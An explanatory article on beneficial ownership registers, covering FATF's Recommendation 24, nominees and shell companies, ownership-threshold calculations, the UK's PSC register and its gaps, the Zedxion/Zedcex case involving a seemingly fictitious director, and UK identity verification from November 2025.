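# Beneficial ownership registers and their record against nominees and shell companies

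## What a beneficial ownership register records and how ownership is hidden from it

A beneficial ownership register is an official record of the people who ultimately own or control companies. An ordinary company register lists directors and, in many countries, shareholders. But a director may be a stand-in and a shareholder may be another company, so a complete and correct list can still omit the people who ultimately own or control the company. Governments introduced beneficial ownership registers mainly to fight money laundering. Tax authorities, corruption investigators and officials who enforce sanctions also use them.

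The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing, sets the international standard on beneficial ownership. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) cites a 2011 study by the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime of more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption. In most of them, the culprits had used at least one company or similar vehicle to hide the owner's identity.

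### An invented company

Suppose a company called Millbrook Ltd owns a warehouse. Its shareholder list names only Tom Reed, who holds all 100 shares and is also the only director. Reed is the legal owner. If he bought the shares with his own money, votes as he pleases and keeps the dividends, he is also the beneficial owner, and a register that names him as such is correct.

Now suppose that Reed has a private agreement with Vera Lang. He votes as she instructs, passes the dividends to her, and has given her a signed, undated letter of resignation. Reed is still the legal owner, but Lang is the beneficial owner. Reed is a nominee, a person or company that holds shares or a directorship in its own name on behalf of someone else, and Lang is his nominator. Millbrook's documents have not changed. FATF reports cases in which nominees signed such letters so that the real owner could dismiss them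 at will and even backdate the dismissal. The trade name for the service is "signature for sale".

Lang could also put a company between herself and the warehouse. She sets up Oakhurst Holdings in another country and has it buy Reed's shares. Oakhurst has no staff or customers and exists only to hold the shares, which makes it a shell company. Anyone who reads Millbrook's shareholder list finds Oakhurst and has to start again at a foreign registry, where the name on file may be another nominee. Nominees and shell companies are easy to combine. FATF describes one structure with a company in one jurisdiction, a formation agent in a second, a nominee director from a third and a corporate shareholder from a fourth, so that no single country's authorities see all of it.

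Neither device is unlawful in itself. Brokers hold shares in their own names for clients, and ordinary business groups commonly use holding companies. FATF accepts that many nominee arrangements carry little or no risk. The troublesome ones are often informal. A cousin or an employee stands in without a contract, or someone short of money signs for a fee. A country therefore cannot get rid of nominees just by removing them from its laws.

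### Who counts as a beneficial owner

FATF defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. This includes anyone with "ultimate effective control". Because "only a natural person" can qualify, whoever applies the definition has to follow the chain of ownership or control through every company until it reaches a human being. The definition does not provide for a company that no human being owns, or for an AI system that makes a company's decisions in practice.

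Most countries set a percentage threshold for beneficial ownership. FATF lets them choose the threshold but caps it at 25%, and suggests a lower one where the risk of money laundering is higher. In the UK, the legal term for a beneficial owner whom a company must register is a person with significant control (PSC). The UK threshold is *more than* 25% of shares or votes, according to the government's guide for companies, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025). If four people each own exactly 25% of a company, none of them meets this threshold, though all four would meet a threshold of "25% or more".

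A percentage cannot capture every kind of control, so the definition also covers control by other means. Some shares carry extra votes, which can put a small shareholder in charge. A right to appoint most of the senior managers has the same effect, and so may a loan that the lender can convert into voting shares, though a bank that merely lends will rarely count. Control may also rest on an informal link such as a family tie. The UK version of this idea is "significant influence or control", which the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) explains. FATF concedes that informal control is hard to detect and will play a smaller part in a registry's routine data collection. In practice, then, registries rely mainly on the percentage. Some service providers, aware of this, have marketed companies without shares as a way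 to defeat disclosure rules, since these companies have no shareholdings to test.

### Two calculations

Suppose Lang owns 60% of Oakhurst, Oakhurst owns 40% of Millbrook, and many small investors own the rest of Millbrook. How much of Millbrook does Lang own?

One method is to multiply the stakes along the chain: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. This gives Lang 24% of Millbrook, just below the threshold, so nobody has to register her as an owner. The figure is a fair measure of her share of the profits but a misleading measure of her power, because with 60% of the votes in Oakhurst she alone decides how Oakhurst casts its 40% in Millbrook.

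The UK uses a majority-stake rule instead. Whoever holds a majority stake in a company, for instance most of its votes, counts as holding everything that the company holds. The rule therefore attributes Oakhurst's whole 40% to Lang, and she is a PSC of Millbrook. (This assumes that Oakhurst is a foreign company without a stock exchange listing. If it were an ordinary UK company, Millbrook would enter Oakhurst, and Lang would appear only in Oakhurst's own entry.)

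The gap between the two methods widens as the chain grows, and it does not always run the same way:

| Lang's position | By multiplication | By the UK majority-stake rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of a company that owns 40% of Millbrook | 24%, not registrable | 40%, registrable |
| 60% at each of three levels, the last being Millbrook | 21.6%, not registrable | 60%, registrable |
| 40% of a company that owns all of Millbrook | 40%, registrable | nothing, not registrable |

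In the second row, Lang has a majority at every level and fully controls Millbrook, but multiplication does not identify her as a beneficial owner. In the third, multiplication counts a large economic interest that the majority-stake rule leaves out, unless she controls the intermediate company in some other way. Someone who knows which method a country uses can arrange the percentages to avoid being identified.

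Owners can also stay below the threshold without an ownership chain. Five people each own 20% of Millbrook, so none exceeds 25% and none is registrable on shareholding alone. A threshold of 20% or more would cover all five, but it would help only a little because, as FATF points out, a company with as few as six shareholders can then have nobody who reaches it.

If the five really do act independently, Millbrook's entry saying it has no PSC is true. If they have agreed in advance how they will vote, the UK government's rule on joint arrangements treats each of them as holding all the shares that the five hold together, and Millbrook must register every one of them. The agreement need not be in writing or enforceable in court. If instead three of the five are nominees for Lang, she holds 60% and is the only PSC. The shareholder list is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the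 private dealings behind it.

FATF prescribes a fallback for when no beneficial owner can be found. Whoever is collecting the information looks first for people with a controlling ownership interest, then for people who control the company by other means, and, if neither search succeeds, records a senior manager. The record should give the manager's position and should not present the manager as an owner, since the fallback doesn't change the definition of a beneficial owner. On the UK register, a company that has taken reasonable steps and found nobody must instead report that it has no person with significant control (PSC).

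The fallback at least gives the authorities someone to question. But it also makes it easy for an owner like Lang to stay hidden, because Lang can choose the manager. A reader who overlooks the label will mistake an employee or a nominee director for the owner.

### Recommendation 24

FATF set the first international standard on beneficial ownership in 2003 and strengthened it in 2012. The standard is now Recommendation 24 of FATF's forty, which governments implement through their own laws. The early results were poor. In its country evaluations, FATF found that only 9% of countries were effective enough at preventing the misuse of companies and similar vehicles, the lowest figure for any outcome it assesses. Fewer than half had rules that complied or largely complied with Recommendation 24.

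FATF tightened its standard in March 2022. Countries must now ensure that their authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date ownership information. Information is adequate if it is sufficient to identify the owner and how he or she owns or controls the company, and accurate if someone has verified it. To keep it up to date, FATF suggests recording any change within about a month. Companies must hold the information themselves. A public body must hold it too, unless the country has another mechanism that gives the authorities rapid and efficient access. A central register is therefore the normal way to comply but not the only one, and it need not be open to the public.

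The revision also added definitions of "nominator" and of "nominee shareholder or director", according to the list of amendments kept with the Recommendations (FATF 2012). A country must now do at least one of three things: make nominees disclose their status and their nominator, license them, or prohibit them and enforce the prohibition. Disclosure and licensing suit professionals who offer nominee services openly, but they do much less about a cousin who acts as a nominee and will not apply for a licence.

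### Checking the person and checking the claim

FATF divides the verification of an entry into two parts. Identity verification establishes that the named person exists and is who he or she claims to be, usually by means of a passport or a match with a government database. Status verification establishes that this person really is the owner or controller. FATF suggests three lines of inquiry for it:

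- whether the person has shares, votes or control rights that meet the definition;
- whether the person exercises those rights in his or her own name, or on the instructions of an undisclosed third party;
- whether the declared owner is plausible, given the company's structure and risk profile.

*Unmasking Control*, an International Monetary Fund guide (Berkhout and Fernando 2022), counts information as accurate only when someone has checked the beneficial owner's identity and status against reliable, independent sources.

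FATF is less strict. It ties the amount of checking to the level of risk, and would allow a country to check identity alone for, say, a very small company whose legal owner, director and beneficial owner are all the same person. This would save effort, but Millbrook is such a company on paper, with Reed as its only shareholder, only director and declared owner. So is any other small company fronted by a single nominee.

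Identity verification can be very thorough. *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information*, a guide from Open Ownership, a non-profit that advises governments on these registers, uses a World Bank scale with three levels. At the lowest level, people only state who they are. The middle level requires a credential such as an identity document, which someone checks in person or remotely. The highest level adds biometrics and an in-person or supervised check. Open Ownership places FATF's suggested minimum at the middle level.

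Suppose the registrar requires the highest level of identity check. Reed brings his passport, an official compares his face and fingerprints with the record, and he passes. He would also have passed if he owned Millbrook outright, because the name, date of birth and nationality in a passport don't depend on whose instructions its holder follows. Since owners and nominees are equally likely to pass, passing is no evidence that someone is one or the other. If one in ten declared owners were nominees before the check, and the check deterred none of them, one in ten of those who passed would be nominees.

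The passport check still weeds out invented people and stolen identities, so Lang needs a real accomplice whom the police can find and question. It can also contribute indirectly to status verification. Open Ownership explains that a permanent personal number lets users of a register tell whether two entries concern the same person. If Reed turned out to be the declared owner of 300 unrelated companies, that would be a strong hint that he was a nominee, although no single passport check could reveal the pattern.

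Status is harder to verify because the usual documents establish only legal ownership. FATF lists share certificates, shareholder registers and board resolutions among the papers to review, and all of them would confirm that Reed is the owner, because legally he is. His agreement with Lang is either kept private or unwritten. The evidence that might expose her is mostly outside the company's filings, such as a power of attorney, the source of the money that paid for the shares, or the bank account that receives the dividends. FATF treats a person's use or enjoyment of a company's assets as a possible reason to investigate further, and the UK government advises companies to consider whether voting patterns suggest that some shareholders are acting together. FATF describes the search for undisclosed nominees as investigative, and expects the police or regulated professionals to do it where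 a registrar does not.

The design of the form also affects how much anyone can check. Open Ownership criticises the UK register for recording shareholdings only in broad bands and not showing whether a holding is direct or indirect. If three people each declared exactly 45% of the same class of shares, the 135% total would show an error, but if each ticks "25–50%", their entries look the same as those of three people who own 30% each.

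### Five questions for any register

Registers differ a good deal in their legal form, but anyone can compare them by asking the same five questions.

- Who declares? Usually the company does, sometimes with a separate duty on the owner to come forward. A hidden owner who controls the company also controls what it files.
- Who checks identity? It may be the registrar, or a professional such as an accountant or notary whom the client pays, or nobody.
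- Who checks status? Some countries require banks and other regulated firms to report discrepancies between the register and what they know about their customers. FATF regards such reports as a supplement to verification and not a substitute for it.
- Who may look? The authorities always can. FATF leaves wider access to each country, which has to weigh it against the owners' privacy and may show outsiders less detail or demand a reason for the request. Every reader whom the rules exclude is one person fewer who might notice a mistake.
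- What does a false entry cost? Because preventive rules work badly against informal nominees, FATF puts more weight on punishing false declarations. The size of the penalty is only half of the matter. A fine of £10,000 with a 1% chance of discovery amounts to an expected cost of £100, and a nominee who receives £500 for a signature will still come out ahead.

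## The UK register of persons with significant control, 2016 to 2025

The UK was among the first countries to publish the beneficial owners of its companies. From 6 April 2016 most UK companies had to keep a list of their persons with significant control (PSCs), and from 30 June they also had to send it to Companies House, the government's company registrar, which put it online. Anyone could look up a company or download the whole register free of charge. OpenOwnership and Global Witness, in *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register* (2017), credited the UK with setting new standards by releasing the data in bulk. (Global Witness is a campaign group that investigates corruption.)

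Companies made the declarations themselves, and for most of the next ten years nobody checked them. Companies House did not ask declared owners to prove that they existed or that they owned any of the company.

At first, companies reported only once a year, in their annual "confirmation statement". Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* reports that 1.3 million of 3.5 million companies had filed by 17 November 2016. In June 2017 the government required more frequent updates and extended the duty to Scottish limited partnerships, among others. The scheme still excluded companies on the main stock exchanges, because other disclosure rules cover them, and foreign companies that had only a UK branch.

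Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, counted the owners and entities on the register at the end of this period. They excluded dissolved companies and ended relationships, and merged records that concerned the same person. That left 5.2 million individual owners, 6.1 million companies and other entities, and 6.5 million links between owners and entities. Individuals accounted for 96% of the links and intermediary entities for the other 4%, or roughly 260,000. The usual entry therefore shows a company with about one individual owner and no intermediary entity.

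### The five conditions and the nominee rule

Under *Companies Act 2006, Schedule 1A* (2016), an individual is a PSC of a company if he or she meets at least one of five conditions:

1. holding more than 25% of the shares, directly or indirectly;
2. holding more than 25% of the voting rights, directly or indirectly;
3. holding the right, directly or indirectly, to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
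4. having the right to exercise, or actually exercising, significant influence or control over the company;
5. having or exercising such influence or control over a trust, or over a firm that is not a legal person, whose trustees or members meet one of the other conditions or would do so if they were individuals.

The fourth condition is the widest, but the law firm RPC, in its *Guide to people with significant control*, expects it to matter only in limited circumstances.

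The Schedule treats a share that someone holds as nominee for another person as held by that other person "and not by the nominee". In the case of Millbrook Ltd, Tom Reed's 100 shares count as Vera Lang's. A correct entry on the PSC register would name Lang alone and leave out Reed, the only shareholder. A similar rule covers votes and other rights. If Reed can vote only as Lang instructs, or only with her consent, the votes count as hers. As with joint arrangements, their agreement need not be enforceable in court, but it must have some degree of stability.

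Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner* gives the example of an oligarch's personal chef who owns a Panamanian company, which owns a UK company with local directors. Before 2016, a search at Companies House would have led no further than the Panamanian company. Under the PSC rules, the UK company has to name the oligarch, and if it names the chef, it has filed a false statement. The nominee is therefore breaking the law rather than exploiting a gap in it, though the breach may go unnoticed.

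A company must take reasonable steps to identify its PSCs, and can question anyone who may know who they are. People who refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse commit a crime, according to the government's *Summary guidance for companies*, and the company can restrict the shares or votes of anyone who withholds information. These powers help an honest company with a secretive shareholder, but they achieve nothing at Millbrook, because Lang controls the company that would have to question her. *Companies Act 2006, Part 21A* also allows ministers to make regulations requiring companies to find out which of their shareholders are nominees, and for whom. The regulations could also place duties on the nominees.

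### Entries that contain no person

If a company is owned by another company, the UK government requires it to register that parent instead of a person if the parent meets one of the five conditions and either reports its own PSCs to Companies House or has voting shares on a recognised stock exchange. The company registers the first such parent in its ownership chain and does not have to identify the owners above it. A reader looking for the human owner has to open the parent's entry and follow the chain from there.

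This saves a lot of duplicate filing, and works as long as every link in the ownership chain leads to another disclosure. An unlisted company in Panama discloses nothing in the UK, so a UK company it owns must name whoever is behind it. Listing the Panamanian company itself as the owner is normally a breach, and is unusually easy to spot.

The other entry that names no person is the statement that a company has no PSC. The company declares that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that no person or parent company qualifies. A false statement of this kind is the easiest to make because it requires no invented name or willing accomplice.

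### What analysts found in the open data

Global Witness (2018) and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK carried out the largest analysis of the register up to that time. They checked more than 10 million corporate records for mistakes and suspicious signs, and compared the register with other datasets. Almost 3.6 million companies (87%) had filed at least one beneficial owner, and more than 335,000 (around 8%) said they had none.

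The group repeated the exercise a year later. The table gives the counts from Global Witness's *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, with the most likely innocent explanation for each.

| What the analysts counted | Companies | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that declare no beneficial owner | 336,224 | Nobody holds more than 25% |
| Companies that name a foreign company as ultimate owner | 8,872 | The foreign company has a stock exchange listing |
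| Companies whose owner controls more than 100 companies | 6,711 | A property developer may use one company per building |
| Companies in circular ownership structures | 487 | None that is obvious |

In a circular structure, company A owns B, B owns C, and C owns A. Following the chain never leads to a person, even though someone must be signing the companies' documents. These structures were rare, with 487 cases, but a computer can find them all in one pass, and Companies House could have used the same check to reject them.

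The 6,711 companies owned by people who each own many companies are a better lead on nominees. If each company has only one such owner, there are at most 66 of these owners, few enough for an investigator to check by hand.

Some entries were plainly implausible or impossible. Global Witness found a London address where at least two company service providers appeared to host companies controlled by children under two, who supposedly had votes and the right to appoint directors. Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021) repeats the group's total for 2018, about 4,000 beneficial owners under two, including one not yet born. A baby can lawfully own shares, and some of these cases may be errors in the date of birth, but a simple validation rule would have flagged them all.

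Comsure also repeats a comparison that required analysing many entries together. More than 40% of the beneficial owners of Scottish limited partnerships were nationals of a former Soviet country or companies incorporated in one, compared with 0.1% for ordinary limited companies. This does not make any single partnership suspect, but investigators could see from it which legal form to examine, at a time when UK partnerships repeatedly appeared in money-laundering scandals such as the one at Danske Bank's Estonian branch.

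Global Witness found 8,872 companies that named a foreign company as their owner. Tax Policy Associates searched more broadly for companies that declared no proper owner and found 50,000. The two groups used different definitions of an improper entry, so the higher total is poor evidence that the problem grew.

Several of the other warning signs were weak. Global Witness flagged 7,848 companies for sharing an owner, officer or registered postcode with a company suspected of money laundering. A shared postcode means little, because one building can be the official address of thousands of unconnected firms. The group also found 345 companies with an owner who had been disqualified as a director, but disqualification only bars a person from running a company, not from owning shares in one.

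Bulk analysis can find only entries that are incomplete, contradictory or statistically odd. If Reed is a nominee but declares himself the owner of Millbrook and of no other company, his entry is complete and consistent, and analysis of the register alone will not detect it. The studies therefore measure careless filing much better than well-hidden deception, and none of them can be used to estimate how many declared owners are nominees.

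### Zedxion, Zedcex and "Elizabeth Newman"

Zedxion Exchange Ltd and Zedcex Exchange Ltd were cryptocurrency exchanges. Both used a mass-registration address, 71–75 Shelton Street in London's Covent Garden, and both told Companies House that they were dormant, meaning they did no business.

TRM Labs' *How Two UK-registered Companies Moved Over a Billion in Stablecoins* describes the two companies as a single exchange serving Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite military force that the United States and others list as a terrorist organisation. TRM traces payments on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. It attributed IRGC-linked flows of about $24 million in 2023, $619 million in 2024 and $410 million in 2025 to the exchange. The 2024 flows made up 87% of the exchange's traffic that year.

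The Jerusalem Post cites the US Treasury for a far larger figure, $94 billion in total transactions through Zedcex since August 2022. TRM's yearly amounts and percentages imply only about $1.6 billion through the addresses it could attribute to the exchange. The Treasury total may include trades that were never recorded on a blockchain, or volumes that the exchange only advertised, so the roughly $1 billion in traced IRGC money is the safer figure.

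The public filings give this sequence:

- In May 2021 a Dutch national, Mehmet Hasancebi, set up Zedxion.
- On 28 October 2021 "Babak Morteza", an Emirati born in March 1974, became a director. TRM reports that he was also the registered PSC.
- On 10 August 2022 "Elizabeth Newman" became a director. Companies House's *ZEDXION EXCHANGE LTD* page describes her as a chief executive born in February 1985, a citizen and resident of the Dominican Republic.
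- On 16 August 2022 Morteza resigned.
- On 22 August 2022 Zedcex came into existence at the same address, with Newman as director and PSC and a stated capital of £1 million.

The US Treasury identifies Morteza as Babak Morteza Zanjani, an Iranian financier. The US and the EU sanctioned him in 2013 and later took him off their lists under the nuclear deal with Iran. An Iranian court sentenced him to death in 2016 for embezzling state oil money, and the sentence stood until 2024. He was a director of a UK company for nearly ten months while under that sentence. His entry gave only part of his name, so a search for "Zanjani" would have missed it.

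No one has found evidence that Newman exists. Reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, searched for months and found no passport record, migration history or other trace of such a person, according to Iran International's *Fake CEO and cat photos help uncover billion-dollar IRGC crypto network* (2026). A marketing video from March 2022 introduced "Elizabeth" as executive director, but the woman on screen was a model from a Shutterstock stock clip. Other members of the "team" also seem to have come from stock footage.

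DomainTools Investigations, a group that studies who is behind websites, is more cautious in *The Zedxion Corporate Nexus* (2026). It calls Newman a "potential cutout" and treats her as the centre of operations after 2022. It cites a customer-support profile in her name from early 2022, which has a Zedxion developer's email address, and correspondence in her name with another crypto exchange. Both show that someone was using the name, which is compatible with OCCRP's conclusion that she was fictitious. The US Treasury's sanctions of July 2026 also fit that conclusion. They named four more individuals, including managers of firms that supported the exchanges, but not Newman, the registered director of both exchanges.

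An invented owner would fail any serious identity check, but before November 2025 the UK did not require one.

The blockchain evidence ties the exchanges to the IRGC, but it doesn't by itself show that Zanjani ran them. To make that case, investigators relied on his earlier directorship, his name in the hidden data of Zedxion's white paper (its public description of the project), and a video in which he promoted Zedcex. They also looked into his partner, Solmaz Bani, who had registered websites for the business. In May 2024, Zedxion's Telegram channel showed a white cat with grey-brown markings and a purple bell on its collar. A nearly identical cat with the same collar appeared on Bani's Facebook account in February 2025. Radio Zamaneh concludes that Bani probably played an operational role behind the Newman persona.

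The cat would prove little on its own, but the website registrations and the old company filings are stronger evidence. The US Treasury was convinced enough to sanction Zanjani and both exchanges on 30 January 2026. Zanjani denies the connection, and OCCRP's *US Sanctions Family of Iranian Tycoon* (2026) quotes him as saying that the sanctioned companies outside Iran have never had a commercial relationship with him. That denial is inconsistent with the register if the Treasury is right that he and Babak Morteza are the same man.

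The exposure began outside the registry in July 2025, when a partner organisation asked DomainTools whether a Zedxion web domain looked strange. DomainTools investigated with TRM, but at first shared its findings only with trusted agencies. TRM published in January 2026 and OCCRP on 27 February. Because Companies House still displays former directors, TRM could see that Zedcex had appeared within days of Zanjani's departure from Zedxion, with the same new director and the same address. An entry more than four years old therefore helped to identify the controller hidden by the current one.

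### Enforcement before and after March 2024

Filing false information was already a crime when the PSC register opened, but prosecutions were very rare. In March 2018 a 65-year-old company director named Brewer pleaded guilty at Redditch Magistrates' Court and had to pay more than £12,000. In 2016 he had formed Cleverly Clogs Ltd and made three people its directors and shareholders: James Cleverly MP, an imaginary Israeli, and Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for Companies House. Tax Research UK's *Companies House is a national disgrace* (2018) includes a report that this was thought to be the first successful prosecution of a director under laws in force since 2009. The names Brewer chose suggest that he wanted to make a point about the register, not hide money. A false entry naming the responsible minister is easy to detect, so the case is little evidence of how likely someone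 like Lang is to be caught.

*UK government's no questions asked approach to companies*, a 2019 analysis by Global Witness, traced the problem to the registrar's legal position. Companies House had neither the legal powers nor the resources to question what companies sent in, so it registered any form that was complete.

Since March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has allowed the registrar to query information and remove it from the register. The registrar can also strike off a company whose application for incorporation was misleading, false or deceptive.

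Zedcex is a useful test of these powers because its whole file is public. Companies House's *ZEDCEX EXCHANGE LTD* page lists five filings between April 2024 and June 2025. Two were accounts for a dormant company and three were confirmation statements reporting no changes. All five arrived after the registrar gained the power to query them, and all went on the register. In the same period, according to TRM's figures, hundreds of millions of dollars of IRGC-linked money passed through the exchange.

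On 25 February 2026, 26 days after the US sanctions and two days before OCCRP's article, Companies House moved Zedcex's registered office to its own default address in Cardiff. On 25 March it removed the notification of Newman's control and a later change to her details from the register. Zedcex's first notice of compulsory strike-off followed on 7 April. Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* (2026) reported on 20 March that Zedxion had received a similar notice. According to OCCRP, the false statements in that case appear to concern the identity of the shareholder and PSC.

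Removing a false name from the register does not reveal the true owner. Newman's PSC entry had stood for three years and seven months, and when it was removed, nothing on the register pointed to Zanjani instead. Striking off is also a mild sanction for a company that used its UK registration for little more than an address and a certificate, because the website, the tokens and the people can continue elsewhere. DomainTools describes the network's UK companies as disposable for this reason.

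### What public access made possible

Outsiders found nearly all of the abuses described above. Global Witness could count circular chains and infant owners only because anyone could download the whole register. Tax Policy Associates used the same data to look for missing owners, and accuses the businessman Douglas Barrowman of having his companies declare false owners.

Reporters have also started investigations from single entries, including doubtful ones. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* describes New Life Global Networks LLP, a UK firm in an international agency that had brokered thousands of low-cost surrogate births. Two nominee companies in the Marshall Islands owned it. Without the PSC rules the trail would have ended there, but the firm had to name the person behind them, and it named a Georgian citizen. In 2022 Finance Uncovered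 and the Georgian outlet iFact investigated him and found reason to doubt that he was really in control.

When nobody checks a register's entries, publishing them can mislead people into thinking they have been confirmed. OCCRP argues that the UK gave the exchanges "a veneer of Western legitimacy" by letting Newman front them. That is a fair criticism of unchecked data, but a closed register would not necessarily have done better. If Companies House had accepted the same declarations and shown them only to officials, Newman would have been just as easy to invent, and TRM and OCCRP would have had much less information to work with.

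Public scrutiny is also uneven. The investigators who exposed Zedcex could compare the filings with blockchain records, website registrations and photographs, and the sums involved justified months of work. A journalist has no reason to start investigating a company like Millbrook, which has a single warehouse and one plausible owner. Indicator's guide for investigators, *Finding the real owner of a company*, ranks Companies House among the world's most useful registries but warns that its entries often omit the person who is really in control.

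## UK identity verification since November 2025

Since 18 November 2025, directors and persons with significant control (PSCs) of UK companies have had to prove their identity to Companies House. The duty comes from the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which had already given the registrar power to query filings. It applied immediately to new companies and new appointments, while existing companies had a transition period until 17 November 2026. In its 2024 plan for the whole reform, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, Companies House expected more than 7 million people to be checked.

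Under *The Registrar (Identity Verification and Authorised Corporate Service Providers) Regulations 2025* (2025), people must supply their name, any former names they used in business, their date of birth and any other personal details the registrar's rules require. They pass once the registrar, or a firm the registrar has authorised, is satisfied that these details are true. None of them concerns the company, so the check verifies people's identity but not their status in it. If Tom Reed is registered as the owner of Millbrook Ltd, Companies House now establishes that he exists and that he is the person using his name, but it still accepts his claim to own the company unless something prompts a query.

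### Two ways to get a personal code

Companies House (2025) divides the procedure into two steps. A person first passes an identity check and receives a unique Companies House personal code. They then give Companies House the code, with a statement confirming verification, for each role they hold on the register.

The free way to pass the check is GOV.UK One Login, the British government's general login system. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country, a UK photo driving licence or one of several UK immigration documents. Some UK residents without these can instead give their bank details and National Insurance number and answer security questions. Others can go to a Post Office, where staff photograph them and scan their ID, according to Companies House.

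Instead of using One Login, people can verify their identity through an authorised corporate service provider (ACSP), such as an accountant, solicitor or formation agent, which may charge a fee. Every ACSP must register with Companies House and have a UK anti-money-laundering supervisor. Clients can live in any country. One Login relies mainly on biometric passports for people abroad, and Companies House estimated that about 2% of those on its register may be unable to use it because their countries issue no biometric documents.

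Companies House lets ACSPs check identity documents in two ways. They can use software to test the chip and security features of a single document, such as a passport, or have someone trained to spot forgeries examine two documents, one of which can be a utility bill. Under both methods, the ACSP must compare the client's face with the photograph, and in a remote check it must make sure it is dealing with a real person. It should also look for evidence of everyday activity, such as recent bank transactions, in case someone has invented the identity.

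The ACSP then sends Companies House the client's details and the reference numbers of the main documents, but no copies. The ACSP must keep the copies for seven years, and failing to keep proper records can lead to up to two years in prison. Companies House therefore relies on the ACSP's judgement unless it uses its power to demand those records. Companies House can suspend an ACSP. It can also withdraw the firm's authorisation if it has reasonable cause to think the firm is not "fit and proper", but must first give the firm at least 28 days to object.

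Companies House tells ACSPs that these checks are different from the customer due diligence that firms carry out to prevent money laundering. An accountant who takes on Millbrook as a client may have to ask who owns it, but the statement that verifies Reed's identity has no field for that information.

### Deadlines, and the groups that have none

| Role | When Companies House must have the code |
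| --- | --- |
| New director | Before appointment, or before the company can come into existence |
| New PSC | Within 14 days of joining the register |
| Existing director | With the company's first confirmation statement due in the transition year |
| Existing PSC who is also a director of the company | In the 14 days after the confirmation statement date |
| Existing PSC who is not a director | In the first 14 days of his or her birth month |

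Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives example deadlines. If Millbrook's confirmation statement date was 31 March 2026, Reed had to give his code once as a director, with the statement, and again as a PSC between 1 and 14 April. If he had been only a PSC, with a birthday on 24 February, he would have had to give it between 1 and 14 February. PSCs who need more time can ask for another 14 days.

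Companies House compares the details behind each code with those on the register, and a wrong date of birth prevents the two from being linked until someone corrects it. In its annual review published in November 2026, Companies House reported more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. This helps anyone who searches the register, though most of the errors were probably innocent.

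Several groups do not have to verify yet: people who file on a company's behalf, limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, companies that are members of limited liability partnerships (LLPs), and officers of corporate PSCs. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the government had given a timetable only for the filers. The omission of limited partnerships is awkward because Scottish limited partnerships stood out in the earlier data for having many owners from the former Soviet Union.

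A company's PSC entry can name a UK parent company instead of a person. The reform will eventually require an officer of that parent to verify their identity, but it does not yet. If a company reports having no PSC, only its directors have to verify. Both entries have become more attractive to dishonest owners since November 2025 because inventing a person has become harder.

### What the compliance figures count

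Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had complied and that the registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments. At the end of June, only 42% of people with significant control (PSCs) had verified their identity, but the two sets of figures are nearly five months apart and count different things.

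An appointment is one role in one company. Someone who is both director and PSC of ten companies holds 20 appointments and has to supply the same code for each. *Identity verification*, a guide by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, notes that a record can therefore show verification as outstanding for someone who has already verified for another role. *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, a government announcement from June 2026, put the number of people at nearly 4 million, much smaller than 12 million.

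The company figure is measured differently. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts it more exactly at 88.1% on 11 November, and describes it as the share of companies that had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, the filing in which directors supply their codes. PSCs use a separate service, and the deadlines for those who are not directors depend on their birthdays rather than the company's filing date. A company can therefore apparently count towards the 88.1% while one of its PSCs is unverified. Another 11.4% of companies had not met the requirements and were on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

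*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official data showing that 42% of PSCs had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June, compared with 55% of directors and 50% of LLP members. Geary works for Law Debenture, an ACSP that sells verification. The figures are percentages of appointments, including those of people whose deadlines had not yet arrived (Companies House, 2026).

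If deadlines fell evenly over the transition year, about 60% had passed by the end of June, so lateness accounted for roughly 18 percentage points of the shortfall. Parallel Parliament's *Companies* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that there were 6.54 million PSC appointments in March 2025, and 18% of that is about 1.2 million. But Companies House told Spotlight on Corruption that only 183,000 PSCs were in default in May. The gap may exist because deadlines bunched in the later months, some people were late for many roles at once, or the count of defaults lagged behind the missed dates.

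The 12 million appointments reported in November include both directors and PSCs, so the figure does not show how far PSCs had caught up. PSCs are likely to trail directors because there is less incentive to verify them, even though their role is meant to identify the owner. A company cannot submit its confirmation statement until every director has supplied a code, so one missing code holds up the filing, whereas PSCs submit their codes separately.

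### How companies responded

More than 1.5 million people had verified their identity voluntarily before the requirement took effect. Because some people might have verified anyway, a jump in verifications when the requirement begins is better evidence of the law's effect than the total number of codes issued.

*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026), a research note from the International Tax Observatory, estimates that the binding requirement raised the verified share of people who were both directors and beneficial owners by 46.2 percentage points. Among directors, the estimated rise was between 12.8 and 53.0 points. That whole range is positive, but it is too wide to establish the size of the effect.

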